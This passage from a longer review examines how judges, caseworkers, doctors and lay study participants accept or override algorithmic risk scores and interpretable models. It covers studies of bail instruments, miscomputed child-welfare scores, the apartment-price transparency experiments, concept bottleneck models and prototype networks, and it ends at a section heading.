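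Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that if judges had always followed the advice on alternatives to prison, fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would have reoffended. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may not hold if judges imprisoned the more dangerous people among those with the same score.

Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment at bail hearings. Stevenson found that the requirement increased releases only slightly, and that its effects faded as judges went back to their old habits. A later study by Alex Albright found that Kentucky's judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so giving both groups the same recommendation widened the gap between them.

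### Showing judges what would change the score

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues tested whether more explanation would help judges engage with a score. They added counterfactual explanations to the PSA and tried them on eight sitting judges from two states that use it. These explanations show how the recommendation would change if one fact about the person were different. The PSA uses only nine factors, so the researchers could go through every combination and pick out the single changes that altered the recommendation.

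Each judge thought aloud while deciding invented cases based on real ones, first with the ordinary PSA report and then with the explanation. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real changes to the defendant's record. Once they understood, they ignored the explanations because they saw their job as judging the actual defendant, not a slightly different person. Further coaching didn't help, and none of the explanations changed a decision.

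Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Judges are used to asking whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's action, but not what a formula would have recommended for someone with a different past. Yet the explanations had a practical use that the judges missed. If an explanation shows that a recommendation depends on one old conviction, the judge can verify that conviction and ask what the crime was.

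The study is too small to show how judges in general would respond, since it included only eight judges, who completed an average of 4.4 cases each. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the study also does not show whether the explanations would help a judge notice one. It does suggest that judges may not use the main advantage of a readable score, which is that they can see what drives it.

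### How good judges' overrides are

The best evidence on the quality of overrides comes from courts that assign cases to judges at random, because researchers can compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges in this way and found that only some did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. They were significantly less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm also used information outside it, but they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a person will misbehave.

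Unaided judgement looks worse in another study, by Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges released people whose risk an algorithm put at 75 per cent at nearly the same rate as people at 48 per cent. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people severely when the charge was serious. A judge who overrides a score because the current charge seems minor may therefore be repeating a common mistake.

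Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them and show little sign of relying on them too much. They state that judges with access to the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time, but the table by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives 70 per cent as the agreement rate for judges without the PSA printout and 76 per cent for judges with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion about overreliance is a reasonable description of these courts, but a judge who rarely follows a score can still follow it in the wrong cases.

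### Miscalculated scores at a child-welfare hotline

None of these studies included a score known to be wrong when the judge saw it. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced such scores. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which allegations of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a score from 1 to 20, calculated from a large set of public records on everyone involved in the call. Two models estimate each child's risk of removal from home and of another call to the hotline, and the screen shows the highest score for any child. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the screen marks the investigation as mandatory, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close the case.

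The county later discovered that the tool had been misreading some records, often as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on the workers' screens. Most pairs matched or were close, but some differed enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the screen marked as mandatory, compared with 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They were better at making up for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the rest. The results of the investigations supported these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and for 15 per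 cent of the other investigated families.

The workers could not have done this by reading the model, because the screen showed only the score and any mandatory label, with no factors, weights or explanation. But they had the caller's account and direct access to the county's records, which still held the correct entries. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. If they were checking the score, they were using their knowledge of the case to do it.

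The workers may not have been checking the scores at all. Suppose two calls both show a score of 13, but one should show 18 because the tool missed a long history of neglect. A worker who reads both files and ignores the score will investigate the family with that history more often, without suspecting that the score is wrong. In the same way, the doctor in the earlier example followed correct outputs more often than wrong ones without checking either. The Allegheny data show that workers' independent knowledge protected families from some of the tool's errors, but not that workers recognised those errors.

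De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report that any worker traced the problem to the inputs. They think workers might have found the fault if the screen had shown the values behind each score. But they also see a risk that workers would then have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. The summary would have looked complete but been wrong, because all its values came from the same faulty query.

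The order in which people receive information may matter as much as its content. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, child-protection teams heard the full account of the call before anyone looked up the score. They then discussed only the score, a number from 1 to 20, and not the probability behind it.

### Why people override

The main cases differ in how much of the model people could see, and the differences do not line up with how they behaved.

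| Setting | What people saw of the tool | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County bail hearings | Scores, recommendation and the record behind them | Agreed in 76% of cases, against 70% without seeing it |
| Pennsylvania sentencing | "Additional Information" or "NA" | Largely ignored it |
| Allegheny County hotline | A score from 1 to 20 and any mandatory label | Investigated 66% of cases marked mandatory |

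Allegheny County's workers changed their behaviour noticeably when the risk score arrived. Of the cases that the model would have marked as mandatory, they investigated 58 per cent before the score was introduced and 71 per cent afterwards. This suggests that readability was not the main influence, since the Dane County printout should then have had the most effect and the Allegheny score much less. The places differ in too many ways for this to prove that readability is useless, but it was clearly not necessary for changing workers' behaviour.

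The rule about supervisors is a more likely cause of the Allegheny change. Closing a mandatory case took extra effort, whereas a Pennsylvania judge could ignore the instrument without any. Such a rule makes people more likely to follow a score whether or not the score is right. It probably led to more investigations of dangerous homes, and probably also to some of the investigations in cases labeled mandatory by mistake.

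Fear of blame is another common explanation. A judge may get bad press for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can identify the people who were jailed unnecessarily. This explanation fits Kentucky, where judges rejected many recommendations to release, but not Dane County, where most overrides were lenient.

Both results are consistent with judges keeping to local habit. Dane County's table was harsher than its judges, and they overrode it towards leniency. In Kentucky, where the recommendations were more lenient than the judges, they drifted back towards bail. Stevenson and Doleac likewise found that the influence of Virginia's instrument declined over time. In each place judges seem to have treated the score as a small adjustment to what they would have done anyway, much as the doctors did with the heart instrument. Limited resources can also keep practice from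 changing. The Allegheny hotline investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more, so the score could change which families it investigated but not how many.

This evidence does not rule out a smaller effect of readability, because the Dane County trial compared a full printout with no printout. A court could test readability as a hospital could, by leaving the nine factors off half of the printouts. The court should also ask judges to mark whether they override because of a wrong entry in the record, a fact that the PSA omits, or disagreement with the county's table. Staff can correct a wrong entry the same day, but explaining the points will not reduce overrides that come from disagreement with the table.

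## Testing whether users catch the model's mistakes

The Allegheny County data could not show whether hotline workers recognised wrong scores, because nobody had planned the errors or varied what the workers saw. Experimenters can do both. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran the fullest set of such tests with a transparent model, in four experiments on apartment prices. They first posted the research in 2018 and published it in 2021. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

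### A formula that overvalues bathrooms

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The short version of the model used two factors:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The long version kept these numbers and added six more factors, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Participants saw either the short or the long version, with its weights shown or as a black box, which made four groups. The first two experiments also had a fifth group with no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions for all but one apartment.

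The formula explains 82 per cent of the variation in prices, but it fails when a small apartment has too many bathrooms. The team invented one with a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

and participants saw this figure rounded to $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The team also used a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, and the short formula put it at $1,190,000.

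Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected that showing users a model's weights would help them catch its mistakes, although the hypothesis they registered allowed for an effect in either direction. A user who sees that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom has the information to explain a mistaken price, while a user with a black box can only notice that the price looks odd.

### Smaller corrections from people who saw the weights

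In experiment 1, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments among those twelve.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of final estimate from the prediction | Distance of final estimate from the real price |
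|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight factors, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two factors, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight factors, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The visible two-factor formula was the easiest to simulate, but people followed it no more closely than the hidden eight-factor one. They would have estimated more accurately if they had followed it more closely, because the model's predictions were better than their own. Having a model reduced people's average error by at least $83,000, but seeing its weights did not reduce it further.

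On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's excessive price of $1.5 million than people who did not. All four groups with a model gave higher prices than the group without one. On the real two-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights estimated the price less accurately, but they did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction.

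People who saw the model's weights followed its reasonable predictions slightly less than people who did not, and its worst prediction more, which is the opposite of good checking. For ordinary apartments, they ended up about $12,000 further from the model's predictions, averaged over the short and long formulas. But this difference was small, and the later experiments did not confirm it.

Experiment 2 repeated the test with 750 new people and divided all the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. People again found the visible two-factor formula easiest to simulate but followed it no more closely than the others. They also again corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less when they could see the weights.

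### Judging before seeing the model

In experiment 3, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The team designed this experiment to measure weight of advice, which is how far people move their estimates toward the model's predictions. It again did not differ significantly between the visible two-factor formula and the hidden eight-factor one. But this time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's predictions for the unusual apartments about as much as people who did not.

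People who have already priced an apartment themselves have had to look at its bathrooms, and they can return to their own estimate. In the first two experiments, participants had instead guessed the model's prediction. Those who could simulate the short formula well had therefore just written down a price that was much too high. People with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

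Some participants saw the hidden eight-factor model's predictions labeled "Human Expert", while others saw the same predictions labeled "Model". Both groups followed the predictions about equally closely, so a general distrust of machines probably does not explain their behavior.

Experiment 3 does not isolate the effect of having people judge before they see the model. The team did not randomly assign people to judge before or after, so the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments. Experiment 3 also dropped the task of guessing the model's prediction and cut the practice from ten apartments to three, and either change could have affected the result.

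### Flagging the unusual apartments

For experiment 4, the team used only the two-factor formula and recruited 800 people. Nobody had to guess the model's predictions, which removed the high figure that might have influenced people in the first two experiments. Half the participants saw the weights. When an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, half of each group saw a warning that pointed this out and asked them to take it into account.

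The team used the 726-square-foot apartment again and added one with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. The table shows people's average estimates.

| What people saw | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| No weights, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights and warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
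| No weights, but a warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people who saw the weights took about $70,000 off the model's price for the larger apartment, while people who did not see them took off $180,000. With a warning, both groups took off $230,000. For the smaller apartment, the two groups still differed by $50,000 when warned, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

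Even with a warning, people probably left most of the model's mistake in place, as did those without one. The team invented the larger apartment, so nobody knows its true value, but suppose it was worth $816,000, the formula's price for the same space with one bathroom. The model's price was then $684,000 too high. People who saw the weights and no warning corrected about a tenth of that error, people who saw neither corrected about a quarter, and people with a warning corrected about a third.

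### Was there too much information?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that visible weights cause information overload, in the sense that the extra numbers draw people's attention away from the apartment, not that the arithmetic is too hard. This would explain why the warning removed most of the difference between the groups. It also fits the results for ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, where people who saw all eight weights were worst at simulating the model, followed it least and made the least accurate estimates. But the team noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, and the loss of accuracy in experiment 1 was at most $16,000, or about 1 per cent of the average price.

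The team found no strong tendency for eight weights to do more harm than two on the unusual apartments, although they should have if the amount of information were the cause. In experiment 4, the harm came from a formula with only three numbers, which is unlikely to overload people.

Visible arithmetic may instead be persuasive. Someone who sees $1,050,000 for bathrooms and $726,000 for floor space may feel the price is justified and stop looking for problems. A warning would counteract this too, by giving people a reason to doubt the sum. In experiment 1, people who saw the two-factor formula were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-factor model, but this difference did not recur in experiment 2.

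The experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the team did not record where people looked or how they reasoned. A simple follow-up would be to hide the apartment's details after each estimate and ask how many bathrooms it had. People who had been distracted should often get this wrong, while people persuaded by the arithmetic should remember the three bathrooms but still accept the price.

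### How far the results apply

The participants were American laypeople recruited online, who received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of how accurate their estimates were. A doctor knows more about patients than most people know about Manhattan property, and has more reason to care about a mistake. All four experiments used linear models of apartment prices. The findings about mistakes come from only three apartments, two of them invented and all with the same fault.

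That fault was also visible in the inputs. Anyone who noticed three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment could object to the price without knowing the formula, so people with a black box were at little disadvantage. Visible weights should be more useful when the case looks ordinary and the fault is in the formula. For example, if someone mistakenly gives factor A 1 point instead of 2 in the A-B-C score, a patient with A alone scores too low to be referred to a specialist. Nothing about the patient looks odd, but a doctor who can see the points and knows that A is dangerous might question why it gets only 1. The apartment experiments did not test this kind of fault, so they do not show that visible weights are useless for checking.

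The researchers themselves used the weights to find the model's fault. They saw that the formula put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they designed the invented apartments to exploit this. Unlike their participants, they had plenty of time and were looking for a way to make the model fail, much like experts who inspect a model before deployment.

### Later tests of readable models

Later studies of readable models mostly measured whether people accept a model's advice, without planting errors in it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the time and the weather, with a bonus for accuracy. They could get help from a GAM that was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Half the participants saw plots of the GAM's curves before they started.

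Among people who had to choose in advance whether to use the model, 64 per cent of those who saw the plots chose it, compared with 60 per cent of those who did not. Letting people change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles had a larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51 to 74 per cent. The average error was 109 bicycles with the plots and 116 without them. Both differences between people with and without plots could be due to chance, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect such a small effect on error.

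Sixty-eight people made better predictions than the model, and 67 of them had access to its output. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that these people found and corrected some of its shortcomings. Some may also have been lucky, because each person made only 20 predictions. The study does not show whether the plots would have helped people catch a large mistake.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives some support to showing people how a model works. Participants could adjust forecasts from Prophet, a model that adds up trends and seasonal patterns. Those who received an explanation of the model made the smallest adjustments and had the lowest errors. They probably gained by leaving good forecasts alone, which is useful but different from catching bad ones. Participants who received no explanation reported the best understanding of the model.

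In the workplace, people may reject a model's advice more often when they can read the model. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms*, compared an interpretable and an uninterpretable model in a field experiment at a large fashion company. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, employees were more likely to accept advice from the uninterpretable model. The summary suggests that people who can see how an algorithm works may believe they understand it. If so, they may feel more entitled to overrule it, whether or not it is wrong.

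People also have trouble judging when to rely on a prediction in other settings. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) tested laypeople who used a risk assessment to make predictions. In every condition, participants misjudged how good the assessment's predictions and their own were, and did not adjust their reliance to the assessment's performance.

None of these studies gave doctors, nurses or judges a transparent model with planted errors. So the apartment results can't show how often these professionals would miss a mistake, or whether seeing the model's weights would help them find it.

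### What prompts people to reject an answer

Two small studies asked people how they decided whether to accept an AI's answer. Both tested post hoc explanations of individual outputs, not a transparent model that people could read in full, but they are still useful evidence of how people check.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Participants judged either a person's profession or whether the person earned more than $50,000. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with answers from a random forest, a type of black-box model. Six of the model's answers were wrong.

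For half the cases, participants saw how much each factor or word had contributed, according to a method called LIME. For the other half, they saw two similar people from the training data, with the AI's answer and the correct answer for each. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting an answer:

- They already had a strong opinion. One participant ignored the AI's answer about a truck driver because they knew that some drivers are well paid.
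- They disagreed with how the explanation treated a factor, such as the importance it gave to age.
- They saw a sign that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case, such as a wrong answer about a similar person.

The table combines the results of both tasks for cases in which the AI was wrong.

| Person's first answer | Right in the end, with factor weights | Right in the end, with similar people |
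|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

Participants who saw factor weights abandoned more than half of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. They almost never found the right answer when their first answer and the AI's were both wrong. Seeing similar people helped in both situations, mainly by showing the AI's record on such cases. When the AI was wrong about the current case, participants reached the right answer 20 times out of 23 if it was also wrong about both similar people, but only 9 times out of 33 if it was right about both.

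This clue raised no false alarms in the experiment, because the AI was never wrong about both similar people when its current answer was right. It would raise some in a larger set of cases. Chen and colleagues also describe their numerical results as exploratory because the sample was small.

Some participants' remarks fit the idea that explanations draw attention away from the case. In the profession task, coloured highlights marked the words that counted for or against the AI's answer. One participant said the highlights led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more.

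In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) found a similar problem in a task that required careful reading. Thirty people who had a graduate degree or were studying for one decided whether a machine had assigned medical articles to the right topics. Half the topics were wrong. The researchers showed participants the machine's confidence and highlighted the sentences that had most influenced it. They did not show its word weights, although they could have because it used logistic regression. Each participant judged 12 articles with the confidence and highlighting and 12 without.

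| Average result | Without aids | With aids |
|---|---|---|
| Correct topics accepted | 68% | 72% |
| Wrong topics accepted | 48% | 46% |
| Time per article | 105 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| How well people felt they understood the predictions, out of 7 | 3.3 | 5.3 |

The gap between how often people accepted correct and wrong topics rose from 20 to 26 percentage points, but the underlying differences in accuracy could be due to chance. People clearly took longer and felt more confident. A hospital that judged the aids by staff questionnaires would have considered them a success, even though people still accepted nearly half of the wrong topics.

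In interviews, participants said they rejected a topic with confidence only when they found solid evidence against it. One saw that an article assigned to surgery under COVID-19 was actually about teaching surgeons online during the pandemic. The participant had to understand the article to discover this, because knowing why the machine assigned "surgery" would not have been enough. Some participants read only the highlighted sentences, which could make them miss such evidence. A few also took a confidence of about 50 per cent to mean that the prediction was fairly certain, when it meant that the prediction was very uncertain.

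### Procedures worth testing

A hospital could ask doctors to record their own judgement before it shows them the A-B-C score. The apartment experiments suggest this may prevent visible weights from doing harm. But this step takes extra time for every patient and may make doctors reject the score when it is right. The hospital should therefore compare how often doctors accept wrong scores or reject correct ones, between those who judge first and those who see the score immediately.

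Flagging unusual cases has better experimental support, because the team assigned the warnings at random. But every apartment with a warning was overpriced, so people who lowered every flagged price would have seemed good at catching mistakes. A real warning system will also flag unusual patients whose scores are right, and will miss wrong scores for patients who look ordinary.

Warnings could make doctors less careful with patients who aren't flagged. Suppose a score is wrong for 100 patients, and doctors normally catch 30 of these errors. A warning system flags 25 of the 100, and doctors catch 15 of those. If they relax and catch only 15 of the remaining 75, the total is still 30. A trial of warnings should count the errors doctors miss in unflagged patients and the good recommendations they reject because of a warning.

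Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no strong evidence that showing fewer factors helps people correct mistakes. A hospital using a point score could list only the factors that gave a patient points. That would shorten the display without changing the model, but it would also hide any factor that someone had forgotten to tick. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the formula until the user asks for it, but they did not test this, and busy staff might never ask.

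Chen and colleagues suggest showing doctors how the score performed on a few similar past patients. This would work with either a transparent model or a black box. The hospital would need to know what happened to those patients, and it should choose them by a fixed rule so that nobody can pick cases that make the score look better than it is.

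## Letting users inspect and correct a neural network's intermediate steps

To use a point score, someone has to enter facts such as a patient's age or main complaint. A photograph or an email doesn't come with a list of such facts, and a reader would learn nothing from a formula with one weight per pixel. Neural networks handle this kind of input well but are normally black boxes. Some researchers therefore build networks with a readable stage near the end, where a person can see what the network has detected and, in some designs, correct it.

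### How a concept bottleneck model works

The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A neural network first turns an image or text into a list of named features, each with a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A second step calculates the prediction from those values alone, usually as a weighted sum.

The A-B-C score could serve as the second step. Suppose a network reports B and C in a scan, but not A. The total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the model recommends calling a specialist. A doctor who sees no sign of C in the scan can switch C off, which lowers the total to 1 and reverses the recommendation. The doctor can also flip a feature to see how it affects the recommendation.

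Koh and colleagues found that replacing wrongly detected features with correct values improved their models' predictions. But the corrections came from an answer key, so the result doesn't show whether people would notice the wrong features.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 people recruited online. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each model used six features. These included time pressure and a request to reply for the email model, and a striped chest and a white throat for the sparrow model.

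The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of support: none, the model's answer alone, the answer with the six features, or the answer with features that people could switch on and off. Everyone judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model was right about eight of each person's ten items.

| Support | Emails: accuracy on all items | Sparrows: accuracy on all items | Sparrows: accuracy when the model was right |
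|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Answer and features with switches | 83% | 83% | 89% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of model support than with none, and the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another. The features seem to have helped people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55 per cent of the time, and people who also saw fixed features were right 68 per cent of the time. Because the model was wrong about only two emails in ten, this 13-point gain adds less than 3 points to overall accuracy. The result is also fragile, because each group made only about 180 judgements of emails that the model got wrong, and the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Bogani and colleagues report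 no significant gain of this kind for people who had switches.

For sparrows, by contrast, people who saw the features, whether fixed or with switches, were significantly more accurate than people without support, while people who saw only the answer were not. But neither group with features differed significantly from the answer-only group. The gain over no support came from photographs that the model classified correctly. For the two it got wrong, the published averages imply that people were right about 69 per cent of the time without support, 55 per cent with the answer alone and 50 per cent with fixed features, give or take 5 points. The reported figure with switches is 60 per cent. None of these differences was significant, but they provide no evidence that seeing the features protected people from the model's mistakes about sparrows.

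The switches also directly measure whether people correct wrong inputs. When the model got a feature wrong, people with switches changed it 22 per cent of the time for emails and 33 per cent for sparrows. They changed correctly detected features only 9 per cent of the time for emails and 5 per cent for sparrows, so they were responding to real errors, though they left most of them in place.

### Who used the switches

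About a third of the people with switches never used them (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the sparrow analysis, accuracy with switches rose from 83 to 86 per cent, significantly better than the 79 per cent for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). This result is the main support for the paper's conclusion that interaction makes concept bottleneck models useful.

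The comparison is no longer between random groups. The figures imply that people who ignored the switches were right about 77 per cent of the time. Some of them were probably less careful or less interested. The answer-only group must contain similar people, but nobody can identify them because that group had no switches to ignore. Removing such people from only one group would raise its average even if the switches did nothing.

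Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result because the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. This is somewhat reassuring, but effort may help more with sparrows, where a careful person can look again at the bird's chest, than with emails, where people disagree about what counts as time pressure. Careful participants could therefore do better in the sparrow study but not in the email study, even if the switches didn't help them.

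A fairer test includes all participants and compares those who had switches with those who saw the same features without them. For sparrows, the figures were 83 per cent with switches and 82 per cent without. Even if the whole difference came from the two-thirds who used the switches, they gained less than 2 percentage points on average. The study was not precise enough to rule out a larger benefit, but it does not demonstrate one.

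People were also right more often about the sparrows for which they had changed a feature (88 per cent) than about the others (79 per cent). The analysis accounted for differences between people and between photographs, but it could not account for a person attending more closely to some photographs than to others, which would make both a change and a right answer more likely.

Using the switches may have lowered people's opinion of the model. In both studies, people who used them were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. The two groups' overall trust scores did not differ significantly.

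Bogani and colleagues recommend these models for tasks that people find difficult and for features that are easy to see. This is sensible, but the two studies differed in task difficulty, in how easy the features were to see, and in whether they used text or pictures, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a concept bottleneck model on twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant judged ten photographs of skin that showed either a melanoma or a harmless growth. The model detected 22 features, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified about 70 per cent of the photographs correctly. All participants could adjust the features with sliders, and half also saw heat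 maps of the image areas the model used to detect each feature.

Seven of the twelve doctors made 93 adjustments, of which only 14 changed the model's answer. The doctors who made adjustments were right 78.6 per cent of the time, and the others 78.0 per cent. The corrections often made the list of features more accurate without making the model's diagnosis more accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted different features from those the doctors cared about.

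Doctors agreed with the model's original answer for 66 per cent of the images on which they adjusted features and 82 per cent of the rest. Since the model was right 70 per cent of the time, Furby and colleagues suggest that adjusting features brought doctors' trust closer to the model's true accuracy. The figures don't establish this. Doctors may have adjusted features because they already disagreed, and someone who rejects 30 per cent of answers at random would also match the model's accuracy. The study had no unaided group and no group that saw only the diagnosis, so it can't show whether the model helped the doctors.

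The team also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model that read the cards and recommended moves. The model recommended the right move 99 per cent of the time for half the players and 81 per cent for the rest, who had a version trained on a deck with different aces and sevens. The table shows how often players chose the move that a strategy guide recommends, leaving out the groups that also saw heat maps.

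| What players saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and features | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, features and sliders, for players who never used the sliders | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, features and sliders, for players who used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the features improved play, with p = 0.042 on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence of improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Players who used the sliders played better only when the model was inaccurate, which is when corrections should help. But the difference was not significant, each group had 13 players, and players chose whether to use the sliders. Bogani and colleagues add that a slider is a confusing control for a feature that is either present or absent, such as whether the player holds an ace.

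The lay players had a chance to benefit from corrections, because a misread card is easy to spot and the right move follows from the actual card. The dermatologists had far more knowledge, but the studies are too small and too different to show whether expertise makes people better at using these controls.

### Predictions by resemblance

Other networks explain a prediction by comparing the input with stored examples, called prototypes. ProtoPNet compares parts of a new photograph with small patches from its training photographs, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results. It might explain the label "Savannah sparrow" by showing that the bird's chest resembles one in a training photograph. ProtoTree arranges the patches in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether part of the new photograph resembles that branch's patch.

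*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such justifications help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. It included 19 studies with 50 online participants each, 950 in all, and also covered two methods that use heat maps. The studies used photographs of 200 bird species and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73 per cent of the correct predictions and 54 per cent of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent, so its explanations barely helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

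In the other task, people saw explanations for four possible species and picked the species they thought was right. They were correct 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, where guessing would give 25 per cent. With GradCAM, a post hoc method that adds a heat map to a black box, they were correct 71.2 per cent of the time. For the two prototype networks, Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the model had classified correctly, so this task does not measure whether people can catch those models' errors.

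One reason for the poor results is that the networks' similarity ratings didn't match people's. The correlation between ProtoTree's ratings and people's was 0.06, which is close to zero. Confusion about decision trees is a less likely reason, because participants correctly answered 86.5 per cent of practice questions about a simple tree. Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with larger margins for riskier uses.

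*HIVE* gave people simplified versions of both networks. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with heat maps, scores and weights. ProtoTree has 511 branching points, and participants judged only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by species misrepresents how the models work, and objects to asking people to put numbers on vague ideas such as similarity. These criticisms are fair, but pilot participants had found the full tree overwhelming.

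Better displays may help. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people using ProtoPNet's explanations were right 51.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62.1 per cent for a version that illustrates each prototype with several pictures instead of one. A single picture of a striped chest doesn't show whether the match is about the stripes, the colour or the angle, and several pictures narrow that down.

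### Clinicians reading EEGs

The most encouraging results for prototype networks come from medicine. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype network that sorts EEGs into six classes, including seizures and the repeating patterns that count towards the 2HELPS2B score. Eight medical professionals, none an EEG expert, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without, in random order. With help, they saw the model's probability for each class and a similar recording from its stored examples. Their average accuracy was 47 per cent without the model and 71 per cent with it, and all eight improved.

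The 24-point gain is large, but nobody in the study saw the model's probabilities without the matching example, so much of the gain may have come from the probabilities alone. Medical Xpress (2024), in an article supplied by Duke University, reports that these users also did better than users of a similar black box in an earlier study. The two studies had different participants, and the black box was less accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

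The main results also don't separate out the recordings that the model misclassified. The researchers chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, which probably made the model's errors rarer than they would be on a ward. Barnett and colleagues hope that clinicians will reject a prediction when they notice that a stored example looks nothing like the patient's recording, but they did not test this.

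### Language models built to be readable

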